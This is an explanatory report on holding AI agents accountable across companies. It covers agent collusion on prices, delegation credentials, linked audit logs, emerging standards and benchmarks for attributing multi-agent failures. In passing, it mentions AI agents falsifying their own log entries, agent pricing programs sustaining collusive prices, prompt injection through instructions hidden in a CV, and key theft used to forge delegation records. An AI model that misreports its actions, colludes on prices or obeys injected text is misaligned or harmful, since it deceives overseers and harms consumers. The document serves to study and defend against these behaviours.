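On 30 October 2026, the CMA and the UK regulators for finance (FCA), data protection (ICO) and communications (Ofcom), which work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), published a joint statement on AI agents that act for consumers. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) describes the statement as covering the regulators' current work, their plans to cooperate, and how existing law applies to these agents. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the regulators also set out what they expect of companies that sell personal agents (DRCF, 2026). Regulators can't change the agreement requirement in competition law through either document.

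The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says companies are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built it. It tells them to train agents to comply with the law, monitor them and correct problems quickly. A company is therefore responsible if its agent misleads customers about a price. But the guidance is about consumer law, and a high price displayed honestly doesn't mislead anyone. Alex Stratakis, a competition lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks companies may be responsible for their agents under competition law too. Even if they are, that doesn't settle whether the agents did anything unlawful.

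Personal agents could weaken algorithmic collusion by making more customers switch when a price falls. In the petrol example, undercutting would pay if it brought in €2,400 on the first day instead of €1,400, even with three days of punishment afterwards. But agents that constantly compare prices might also help sellers detect and punish a cut sooner.

### Regulating prices or the design of the software

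Some scholars want to abandon the agreement requirement. Louis Kaplow (2013) argues that the law should target coordinated high prices directly, because customers suffer the same harm whether or not the sellers talked. On this view, the German stations could be liable. Such a rule would be hard to apply because a court would have to work out what the price would have been under competition, and companies would have to predict the court's answer when setting prices. Market investigations partly avoid this problem because they change future conduct without fining anyone.

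A government can also restrict how prices change. Since 2011, Austria has allowed petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, though they can cut them at any time. But slower pricing doesn't prevent coordination. In Perth, Australia, where stations may change their prices only once a day, Byrne and de Roos (2019) found that BP had gradually taught its competitors to follow its price rises. The researchers could reconstruct this from years of public price data, in a market where people set the prices.

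Joseph Harrington (2018) proposes banning pricing algorithms whose design supports high prices by punishing competitors' price cuts, whether or not the companies had any contact. Courts look for communication between people partly because they can't observe a manager's strategy. They can test a program, for example by feeding it a competitor's price cut and observing whether it responds with a punishment.

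Such a ban would be hard to define, because a program that matches a price cut may be competing. It would be even harder to define for language models, because a slight change in instructions can change the prices they set. The CMA more modestly suggests that companies test different wordings of their agents' instructions and add explicit limits against collusion. The advice is sensible, but a company that profits from high prices has little reason to look hard for wording that lowers them.

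Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose an audit that uses the seller's own data to estimate how much more the seller would have earned at a different price if its competitors' prices had stayed the same. The audit doesn't require anyone to understand the program. When both petrol stations charge the high price, either could have made €400 more that day by undercutting the other. A program that passes up this money day after day fails the audit. When both charge the low price, a station would lose €400 by switching to the high one, so its program passes.

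The audit would give records a legal role they don't have now, because a seller would need enough data on prices and demand to prove that its program competes. But a seller would fail the audit for anticipating its competitor's reaction, which Turner thought no court could forbid. The audit can also miss some high prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024) showed that prices can end up well above the competitive level even when one seller uses the kind of program that would pass and its competitor chooses the most profitable response to it.

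## Identifiers, delegation records and logs for AI agents

Germany's competition authority can look up what a petrol station charged at any minute, but there is no such complete record for the rejected job applicant, because the evidence is split among four companies' logs. Those logs don't identify the other companies' agents or share a reference number. Engineers have proposed several kinds of record to fill these gaps. An agent identifier links an agent to the organisation or person it acts for. A delegation credential proves who gave the agent a task and what it may do. Logs with a shared reference number show what each agent then did.

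### Agent identifiers

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare the link between an agent and the person behind it to a car's licence plate. A passer-by can't tell from the plate who owns the car, but the police can. Similarly, Company C wouldn't need to know who is behind an unfamiliar agent, as long as somebody could identify that person if the agent caused harm. A trusted intermediary could hold the names, much as internet providers hold customers' details and can give them to criminal investigators.

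Someone first has to check the identity of the person or company, for example through an existing login, and then link that identity to the agent. The identifier can also carry certificates, for example to confirm that a person regularly reviews the agent's actions. How reliable a certificate is depends on how well its claim was checked. Chan and colleagues cite the company TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One researcher found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than websites without it.

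Each identifier should refer to an agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and memory. Company C might run 50 copies of its screening agent, and one of them might still follow last month's rules. An identifier for the software as a whole would not reveal which copy rejected the applicant. Identifiers could also link an agent to the helpers it creates.

Existing internet identifiers don't do this. An IP address can change, and several users can share it. A login token identifies an agent to one service but can't link the agent's actions across services. Chan and colleagues therefore see identifiers as part of a wider "agent infrastructure" outside the agents. It would include ways to undo an agent's actions and separate channels for agents' traffic, which a service could close in an emergency without shutting out people.

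Companies can already issue checkable identities to running programs. Under a standard called SPIFFE, software checks which program is requesting an identity, and which machine it is running on, before issuing a short-lived certificate. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that the payments company Block uses this method in production. But it also cites figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software.

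### Credentials that limit an agent's authority

An identifier shows which agent made a request, but not whether anyone allowed it to. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving permission with tokens, small pieces of data that one program presents to another. The issuer signs each token with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether its content has changed.

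Suppose the hiring manager at company A wants her assistant to find a structural engineer. She logs in with an identity provider, a service that vouches for users, and registers the assistant there. One token then identifies her and another identifies the assistant. She also signs a delegation token, which sets out what the assistant may do, when the permission expires and where others can check whether she has withdrawn it. The delegation token contains a hash of each of the other two tokens, which is a short code calculated from the token's data that changes if the data changes. If someone tried to attach her permission to a different person or agent, the hashes would no longer match.

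The design builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another, so it should be easier to adopt. South and colleagues also discuss verifiable credentials. An agent can present these without always going back to one identity provider, and can disclose only the facts the other party needs.

The limits in a token work only if a computer can check them. "May query D's degree register" is easy to enforce, but "may not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive. South and colleagues would therefore restrict which databases, files and services an agent can reach. A language model could translate the manager's plain instructions into such rules, and she would approve them before they took effect.

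### How a chain of delegation grows

When B's agent passes the application to C, it needs a new token that covers only the screening. It can get one through token exchange, an existing OAuth method. B's agent presents its own credential and the token it received to an authorisation server. The server checks both and issues a token for use with C that lists the person behind the request separately from the agent now acting. When C's agent does the same before contacting D, the new token can list C's agent as the current agent and B's agent as the previous one.

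The separate entries keep an agent's actions from being logged as those of the person whose login it uses. The OpenID Foundation's "on-behalf-of" method applies token exchange to agents for this reason. Another of the foundation's methods sends a request to the person's phone when the agent needs approval, though Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with the requests.

Each token in the chain should allow less than the one before. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would require services to check the whole chain and reject any step that widens the permission. The token exchange standard is weaker because it lists earlier agents only for information and forbids services from using them to decide whether to grant access.

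Delegation between companies is harder because D also has to trust the server that issued the token. According to one proposal to the IETF, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, token exchange assumes a single organisation or companies that already have a relationship. Even if D trusts the server, it may not be able to tell whether "verify qualifications" is a narrower permission than "screen applicants", because the companies share no vocabulary for permissions. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for tracing authority through several agents back to a person.

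*AIP* (2026) proposes a method that does not need the server. The agent that holds a token can itself add a tighter limit before passing the token on, so the token comes to record every step. This suits agents that have not interacted before, but D still needs to know whose signatures to accept.

None of this is a finished internet standard. *AIP* lists four IETF drafts from early 2026 that each cover part of the problem. One of them still had a placeholder for its security section when Otsuka and colleagues examined it. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) sets out the problem and requirements for delegation between companies, but it too is an individual's draft without official standing.

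### A test with a stolen key

Somebody who steals a company's secret key can sign records in its name. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) tested how such a theft affects a chain of delegation under three designs. In two of them, only the company that receives a task signs the record of who sent it. A thief with company C's key could then create a valid-looking record that company B had sent C an application B had never heard of. In the third design, both companies sign, so the forgery fails without B's key.

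The double signature doesn't help if the thief has both keys, or if the forged step is between two of C's own agents, since only C signs those steps. It also requires B to be online when it delegates the task, and if B doesn't sign, the task stops.

Liu and Yu generated 27,000 faulty chains, for example by removing a company from the middle, and their software rejected every one. The test covered only attacks they had thought of, so others might still succeed. They also ran a small live workflow on one computer, in which one agent found another, delegated a task to it and received an answer written by a language model. The task took 771 milliseconds on average without records, 813 with double-signed records and 826 with simpler single-signed ones. Because the simpler records took longer, much of the difference is probably chance. In a separate run on three cloud servers, creating the records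 took about 4 milliseconds and checking them about 5.

This overhead is negligible next to the time a language model needs to write an answer. However, Liu and Yu controlled every "company" in the test and left out some of the overhead of real deployment, such as encrypted connections. The results are good evidence that the cryptography itself adds little overhead, but they don't show that rival companies would agree to countersign each other's records.

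### One application through linked logs

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) starts from a case much like the applicant's. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The request went through a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

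In this design, each participant records its own actions and passes a shared trace number along with the request. Each record also contains the number of the record that led to it. Both numbers are needed in the recruitment example because A's single request might produce 300 applications. The trace number identifies the search, and the links between records distinguish one applicant from the other 299.

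The table shows simplified records for our applicant. All five carry the same trace number.

| Record | Agent | What it may do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's assistant, for the hiring manager | Find engineers for one post, using outside recruiters | Asked B's agent for candidates |
| 2, following 1 | B's agent no. 6 | Handle applications for that post, using outside screening | Sent application 112 to C |
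| 3, following 2 | C's agent no. 31 | Screen application 112 and check its degrees | Asked D about one degree |
| 4, following 3 | D's checker | Look up that degree | Found no exact match and answered "not confirmed" |
| 5, following 4 | C's agent no. 31 | Screen application 112 | Rejected it because the degree was not confirmed |

An investigator with access to all four logs could trace the rejection back to the hiring manager in minutes. If B's agent had chosen C by itself that morning, record 2 would still show whether the agent was allowed to use outside screening. The investigator would also see that D's answer led directly to the rejection.

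The records don't contain C's rule for unconfirmed degrees. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a record can include evidence of which software was running and how it was configured. With that evidence, the investigator could run the same version of C's agent and see how it responds to a different answer from D. Whether D should have given a clearer answer, or C should have asked for one, would still be a matter of judgement.

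The next table shows how much depends on C.

| What the investigator wants to know | If C keeps no log | If C uses one account for all its agents |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies took part | All four, but only if C passed the trace number on to D | All four |
| Which of C's agents screened her | Only if B or D recorded its identifier | Unknown |
| Who authorised the degree check | D can show this if it kept the token | Traceable to company C, but not to an agent |
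| Why she was rejected | Unknown | "Not confirmed", but not which version of C's rules applied |

If C keeps no log, B's record shows "fail" and D's shows "not confirmed", but nothing proves that one led to the other. C could claim that it rejected her for another reason. D's record is still useful because Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to log the request they received rather than the requesting agent's account of it.

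The shared account matters if C's agents differ. Suppose C was updating them that week, so that some already referred unconfirmed degrees to a person. The log would not show whether the applicant dealt with an old agent or a new one. C also couldn't block the old agents' access without cutting off the new ones. Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers for individual instances so that investigators can tell apart otherwise identical agents.

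### Tampering and the order of events

A company can make its log harder to alter by including in each entry a hash of the previous entry. If D later changed "not confirmed" to "confirmed", the hash in the next entry would no longer match. D could recalculate every later hash, but an outsider who already held one of the originals could detect the change. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want companies to register important records with an independent log that nobody can rewrite. Liu and Yu also number each record by its position in the chain, so that a missing record can be detected.

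Methods such as hash chains reveal later changes to a log, but not entries that were false from the start. OpenAI's agents falsified entries in some of the transcripts that METR examined, and a hash chain would have preserved those entries. It helps to have separate software, rather than the agent, write the log, and to compare that log with the other company's.

The links between records also establish much of their order, because D can't answer a question before C asks it. They don't show the order of independent events. In the earlier server purchase, for example, the buyer lowered its agent's spending limit while the agent was negotiating with a supplier. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a separate type of record for such changes, with the old permission, the new one, who changed it and when. Even with such a record, if the buyer lowered the limit one second before the deal closed, a clock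 that is two seconds wrong could make the deal appear to have closed first. Trading firms have to synchronise their clocks, but no comparable rule covers agents in general.

### The unfinished standard for AI logs

An international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, is nearly complete. It is meant to define what an AI system should be able to log and how to structure the information. National standards bodies could vote on the full draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), until 10 February 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had become a final draft by June. It was still a final draft in the latest listing found, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*.

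The EU is developing a companion standard, EN 18229-1, to support the AI Act's logging rules in Article 12. According to the German engineering association VDE, it will cover how providers choose which events to log and what deployers need for monitoring, and it refers to the ISO standard for guidance. The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk rules apply.

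The published summaries of both standards describe logs of events in an AI system but don't mention a trace number shared between companies or the identity of another company's agent. C could probably follow both standards and still keep a log that nobody can connect to B's or D's.

### What MCP and A2A record

Two widely used protocols already connect agents to other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced, connects agents to one another. For example, B's agent could reach C's agent through A2A, and C's agent could use D's checker as a tool through MCP.

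A2A organises work into tasks. According to the guide to version 1.0 from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, each task has its own ID, a context ID, a current state, a history and any results. B and C could therefore both keep a decent record of B's request. But in an early version of the specification, Google left identity out of the messages and relied on the web connection to establish it. If C saves the messages without the connection details, it may not be able to prove later who sent them.

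The newer *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* leaves tracing to "established enterprise practices". It also lets agents cooperate without revealing their plans or tools, so C doesn't have to tell B that it consulted D. This protects C's business but also hides D from B and the applicant.

In A2A, an Agent Card introduces an agent by describing what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The company that runs the agent writes the card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a card without a signature is only "a suggestion". A signature helps establish who published the card, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party confirms that the card's claims are true.

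MCP pairs each tool call with its response. The June 2025 version of its specification recommends that the agent's software log tool use for auditing, but it doesn't prescribe the log's contents. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that a tool call carried no verifiable link to the permission behind it, and that records were scattered across separate logs for each tool. The number identifying B's task with C would not automatically appear in D's log.

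Companies can add the missing link themselves. The vendor aion offers an A2A extension that passes on a trace number in a standard web format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, recommends that every A2A log entry include a number for the whole workflow, the preceding task, both agents' identities, the permissions used and the outcome. Such entries would give the applicant's investigator most of what they need, but C can use A2A without doing any of this.

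### Agents without identifiers and copied credentials

Identifiers are least useful against agents whose operators don't want to be found or don't know what their agents are doing. OpenAI's agents could post on the German wiki because it accepted edits from anyone. Chan and colleagues think a service that deals only with agents could demand identifiers, but a service that also deals with people and ordinary software would struggle to tell which users need one. Liu and Yu assume a register that admits only approved companies. If anyone could join, an attacker could register and sign valid records.

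Some credentials work for anyone who copies them. Newer designs tie the credential to a secret key that the agent must use to sign each request, so a copied credential is useless without the key. Another approach keeps passwords away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which a custodian holds the password, checks the agent's permission and carries out the operation itself.

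A custodian wouldn't help if an attacker tricked the agent with instructions hidden in an applicant's CV. The agent would make a bad request with a valid permission, and the log would record an authorised action. The log would still be accurate and would help an investigator find the CV, but a valid signature doesn't mean that the action was harmless or that the person behind the agent wanted it.

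After a theft or a mistake, companies also need to withdraw permissions without stopping unrelated work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA, in which an agent shared by several others keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authority to it remains valid. If A withdrew B's authority, C could keep screening applicants for other employers.

It is harder to stop a company from running many agents under one identifier, because software can be copied exactly and the copies can use the same credentials. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce one identifier per instance unless each is tied to particular hardware. Outsiders can check that a request came from company C, but they largely have to rely on C to tell them which of its agents sent it.

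### Secrecy, privacy and storage

A delegation chain that helps an investigator can also reveal the companies' business to one another. If the full chain is sent with the request, D learns that A is hiring a structural engineer. If A receives the full record, it learns that B uses C and might go directly to C next time to avoid B's fee, so B has a good commercial reason to break the chain.

When a request leaves a company, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code, or encrypting the list so that only a chosen auditor can read it. Someone must then be able to turn the code back into names. In US share trading, firms avoid revealing their records to one another by reporting to a central database that regulators can search. Recruitment has no such database, and a job applicant would probably need a court or an authority to obtain the names.

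Tracing also creates risks for the people it is supposed to protect. A number that follows the applicant across companies would make it easier to profile her. EU data protection law limits how long companies may keep personal data and sometimes lets people have it deleted, but a log that nobody can rewrite is designed to prevent deletion. Kühlewind and Birkholz would put only a hash in the permanent log and keep the content elsewhere, where the company can delete it. If the hash covers only a short piece of data, such as a degree number, someone could find the number by hashing every possible one, so the company should add a random value before hashing.

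Privacy also matters for the people behind agents. Chan and colleagues warn that tying every agent to a person could discourage whistleblowers, and that criminals could use leaked records to find out whose agents are worth attacking. They don't think every use of agents should require such a link. The case for keeping the person behind an agent anonymous is much weaker when the agent decides who gets a job than when it looks up medical advice for someone.

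Signatures and reference numbers take up little space. The double-signed records in Liu and Yu's live test came to 2,096 bytes per task, so a million such tasks would need about 2 gigabytes. Complete messages, documents and the agents' reasoning need far more, and somebody has to protect and search them. The US trading audit trail became expensive mainly because of the volume of data. Companies could keep the small records for years and delete most of the content sooner, but the investigator might then know that C rejected the applicant but not why.

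### Who could require the records

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and found that few documented deployments reliably let people trace every important action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards.

Identifiers and records for AI agents are most developed in payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the customer's permission as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and returns a receipt. Visa has a protocol that lets merchants check which agent is buying. The companies involved in these systems, and in Mastercard's Agent Pay in Australia, want this evidence in case a customer disputes a payment.

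An internet standard would make linked records easier to adopt, but work on one has been slow. In May, Kühlewind asked for a session to set up an IETF working group on tracing agents across organisations (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Later that month it held a session on forming a group for agent communication (IETF, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, 2026). Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of their draft in September. Any IETF standard would be voluntary, as would NIST's planned guidance on agent identity.

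Chan and colleagues expect digital platforms to matter most for adoption, because platforms can require their users to have identifiers. A company at the end of a chain has similar power. If D answered only requests that came with a complete chain of delegation, C would have to demand one from B, and B from A. But D might lose customers to a less strict competitor unless everyone who checks credentials had the same rule. Private certification could add some pressure. Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires logs of the whole chain of actions.

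For recruitment and other high-risk uses in the EU, the simplest option is probably to add two fields to the draft logging standard, one for the identifier of the agent at the other end and one for a shared trace number. This would cost C very little. But the standard is one way to comply with the law, not the only one, so C could choose another unless the Commission or the courts read Article 12 as requiring those fields. Agents that book travel would remain outside the rule, and their records would depend on what platforms and customers demand.

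## Experiments on finding which agent caused a failure

Even complete, linked records of the applicant's case would not show whether company D's answer or company C's rule caused her rejection, because a log doesn't record what would have happened if either had been different. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a technical guide, warns that a complete log can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation".

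Failure attribution means identifying the agent, and the step, that caused a multi-agent system to fail. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but another agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer gave the wrong pair. This mistake is easy to locate because the correct output is in the log. Other logs contain several doubtful steps, some of which later agents corrected and some of which made no difference.

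### The first benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs for measuring failure attribution. An algorithm assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system.

Zhang and colleagues call a step a decisive error if correcting it, while leaving the earlier steps unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Correcting either D's lookup or C's rule could have saved the applicant, so under this definition D would probably get the blame, because it acted first.

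Three experts labelled the runs by reading the logs, and discussed uncertain cases until they agreed. They did not rerun the agents with the supposed error corrected, so each label is an informed opinion about what would have happened. Such opinions can differ a lot. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two annotators examined another 30 failed runs and chose exactly the same answer in only 15.

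Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using language models to find the decisive error. A model could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it found the error, or repeatedly judge which half of the log contained it. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent responsible, with 53.5 per cent correct on average. The step-by-step method was best for identifying the step where the error occurred, but it was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

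### What has improved since

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested eight methods on the same runs. The table shows how often the simplest method and their own, BLADE, identified the step that caused the failure without access to the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Hand-designed system (58 runs) | Algorithm-assembled teams (126 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once, 2025 | 3.5% | 13.5% |
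| Whole log at once, 2026 | 24.1% | 50.0% |
| BLADE, 2026 | 31.0% | 54.0% |

Most of the improvement probably comes from better models, since the simplest method accounts for most of it. Guo and colleagues ran every method on Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, which may also have helped. BLADE beat the simplest method by four runs in the first group and five in the second.

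BLADE first estimates which earlier messages each step relied on. It then examines the most likely of these handovers and classifies what the receiving agent did with the information, such as passing on an existing error, repairing it or introducing a new one. Finally, Jev rereads the whole log together with these findings and chooses a step, which may be one the earlier checks did not flag.

Knowing only which agent relied on which helped little. Adding the findings about how agents used the information raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four groups of runs where Guo and colleagues measured this. In the applicant's case, an investigator likewise learns more from C's misreading of D's answer than from the fact that C relied on D.

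In late 2025, *AgenTracer* introduced a small model trained to attribute failures. Its training data came from injecting errors into some runs and replaying others with corrections. On Who&When, the model outperformed much larger ones of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18 per cent.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to this kind of analysis. Guo and colleagues estimate that the model calls BLADE needed to analyze 1,228 runs cost about $1.90 in total. But BLADE still identifies the wrong step in almost half of the easier runs and more than two thirds of the harder ones, so its answer is better used as a starting point for investigation than as a conclusion.

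### Scores that depend on the test

A much larger benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its developers replayed successful runs up to a certain step and injected an error there, so they know where each error is. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed. BLADE found the injected step in 80.9 per cent of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 31.0 per cent for the faulty step in that system's natural failures in Who&When.

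Injected errors may be easier to find for reasons that don't apply to real ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. Injecting the errors had accidentally removed the agent's reasoning from every later step, so picking the last step with reasoning was correct 99.7 per cent of the time. Models trained on these runs scored at least as well, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9. Guo and colleagues had to remove a similar giveaway from the Magentic-One runs, where one field revealed the injected step in 636 of 811 cases.

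The mix of failures can also decide which method looks better. On a third benchmark, AFTraj, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that reads each step in isolation. Both were right 50.3 per cent of the time overall. But the classifier found 65.7 per cent of injected errors and only 20.0 per cent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 per cent of injected errors and 54.5 per cent of natural ones. Someone investigating a real incident should therefore prefer GPT-4.1, although the overall scores don't show this.

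Natural failures can be misleading too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied simulated customer-service agents. Most failures occurred because the agent gave up, and the label marks the point where it did. On some sets of runs, always naming the last step as the cause was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time. Replay confirmed a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures, and on failures of that kind the last-step rule did little better than chance. This problem affects Who&When much less, because rules based only on position are right there at most 16 per cent of the time, so recent scores on it reflect some real skill.

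A failure may also have more than one correct explanation. *DoVer*, which presents a debugging method that tests its diagnoses, found that several different changes could each repair the same failed run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes language models' low scores partly to benchmarks that accept only one answer. In its experiments, a model asked the same question several times identified different causes that people had also considered plausible. Finding several causes is useful to a developer, who can fix any of them, but it doesn't help a court choose between C and D.

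Language models also tend to find a culprit where there is none. *AUDITA* tested them on simulated factory accidents that were nobody's fault, and they named someone every time, although the instructions offered "none" as an answer. These were older models, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged a mistake in 8 of 10 decoy runs, while one human annotator flagged none and the other flagged one.

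### When each company has its own log

Each of these benchmarks provides a single log of the whole system. No published experiment appears to test attribution when the agents belong to different companies and each company has only its own log. A model given only company B's log would probably attribute the failure to C, because the log ends with C's "fail" and has no record of D.

The closest evidence comes from *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026), which studies attacks that spread between agents through the protocols connecting them. Attempts to identify the agents at fault scored 29.7 out of 100 on average with the protocols' ordinary records, and 95.5 when the records also showed which agent had used another's output and what happened as a result. This gain is much larger than any of the better methods has achieved, which is a good argument for linking logs.

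However, the researchers could record everything in their own test, whereas rival companies would have to agree to keep and share these links. The cases were also attacks, so there was an agent at fault to find. Reid and colleagues think that if harm came from many reasonable actions, investigators can attribute it only to the participating agents as a group.

### Measuring each agent's contribution

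Some measures of causation don't require a single culprit. Suppose an online service crashes if it receives more than 100 requests at a time. Three companies' agents each send it 40 requests at the same moment, 120 in total, and it crashes.

Under the usual but-for test, each of the three agents is a cause, because without that agent the service would have received only 80 requests and kept running.

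Now suppose that four agents send 40 requests each. If any one of them had sent nothing, the service would still have received 120 requests and crashed. None of the four is therefore a but-for cause, although their requests alone caused the crash. The first three were but-for causes before the fourth was added, so adding it seems to have excused them.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation avoids this result by allowing changes to the other circumstances. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) sets out its three conditions. First, the act and the outcome must both have happened. Second, some possible change to the circumstances must make the outcome depend on the act. Third, the cause must contain nothing unnecessary, so an agent's requests together with an irrelevant email would not count as a cause, though the requests alone could. All four agents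 are actual causes of the crash, because if one of them had stayed silent, each of the other three would have been a but-for cause.

Chockler and Halpern turn this into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. With three agents, k is 0, so each agent's degree is 1. With four agents, k is 1, because one other agent has to stay silent first, so each agent's degree is 1/2. An act that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other votes must change before any one vote matters, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six people who voted for the winner has a degree of 1.

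The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, instead splits the whole outcome among the participants. Imagine adding the agents one at a time and noting which one causes the crash, then repeating this for every possible order:

Shapley share = number of orders in which this agent causes the crash ÷ number of all orders

If the outcome is an amount, such as a cost, an agent's share is the average amount by which the agent increases it. In this example, the third agent to arrive always causes the crash. Four agents can arrive in 24 orders, and each agent comes third in 6 of them, so each agent's share is 1/4.

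| Requests sent | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents send 40 each | All three | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Four agents send 40 each | None | 1/2 each | 1/4 each |
| Ten agents send 40 each | None | 1/8 each | 1/10 each |
| One agent sends 90, two send 20 each | The agent that sent 90 | 1 for the large sender, 1/2 for each small one | 2/3 for the large sender, 1/6 for each small one |

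### What the measures disagree about

An agent's degree of responsibility indicates how close it came to deciding the outcome alone, so the agents' degrees need not add up to 1. Shapley shares are more suitable for dividing a repair bill because they always add up to the whole. If someone used degrees of responsibility to divide a $1,000 bill among the four agents' owners, each would owe $500 and the service would collect twice its loss.

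They also treat small contributions differently. In the last row of the table, a small sender's degree is half the large sender's, but its Shapley share is only a quarter of the large sender's.

Timing also matters. Suppose that three agents crash the service and the fourth agent's 40 requests arrive a second later. Any three of the four could have caused the crash, so a Shapley calculation that ignores timing still gives each a share of 1/4. Halpern and Pearl's definition can exclude the fourth agent because it considers how the crash actually happened. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with two children who throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone breaks it just before Billy's would have, so Billy's throw is not a cause. But an investigator can make this distinction only if the logs reliably show which requests came first.

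All the measures also depend on the standard of behaviour the investigator compares the agent's actions with, so the same log can give different degrees of responsibility. The degree of 1/2 compares sending 40 requests with sending none. If each of the four agents was instead allowed 25, the service would have kept running only if all four had stayed within their limits. Three others would then have to change before any one agent's choice mattered, so each agent's degree falls to 1/4.

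People's judgements about causes often depend on what is normal, which none of these calculations include. If three of the agents had sent 40 requests every day for a year and the fourth had joined that morning, most people would probably blame the fourth. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that takes normality into account. This definition is closer to how people talk about causes, but it would also make it harder to hold companies responsible for a bad practice they all follow.

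### Replaying a run with one change

The calculations for the overloaded service are easy because the example specifies exactly when the service crashes. Nobody has a comparable rule for how a language model will respond to a different message. To find out, an investigator has to use counterfactual replay, which means restoring the agents to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting them continue.

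*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores diagnoses without human labels by replaying failed runs with one action changed. Canale and Soulis had agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and correcting stock records. Another model then read each failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. Canale and Soulis restored the shop to that point, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue, five times in all.

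The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt even without the replacement. An agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time, for example, will succeed at least once in five attempts about two thirds of the time. Canale and Soulis therefore replayed the agent's original action five times as a placebo, and subtracted this success rate from the rate with the replacement. Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most of the 13 models, by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. There were five failures that no model repaired.

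This is a better test than agreement with a label, because it accepts any correction that works. But a correction can work without fixing the original cause, as Canale and Soulis point out. C could have repaired D's failed lookup by having a person check the degree, but that doesn't prove the problem began with C.

Steps that people label as mistakes do not always lower an agent's chance of success. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* measured how likely an agent was to succeed when it continued from different points in a run. The chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 human-labelled mistakes tested.

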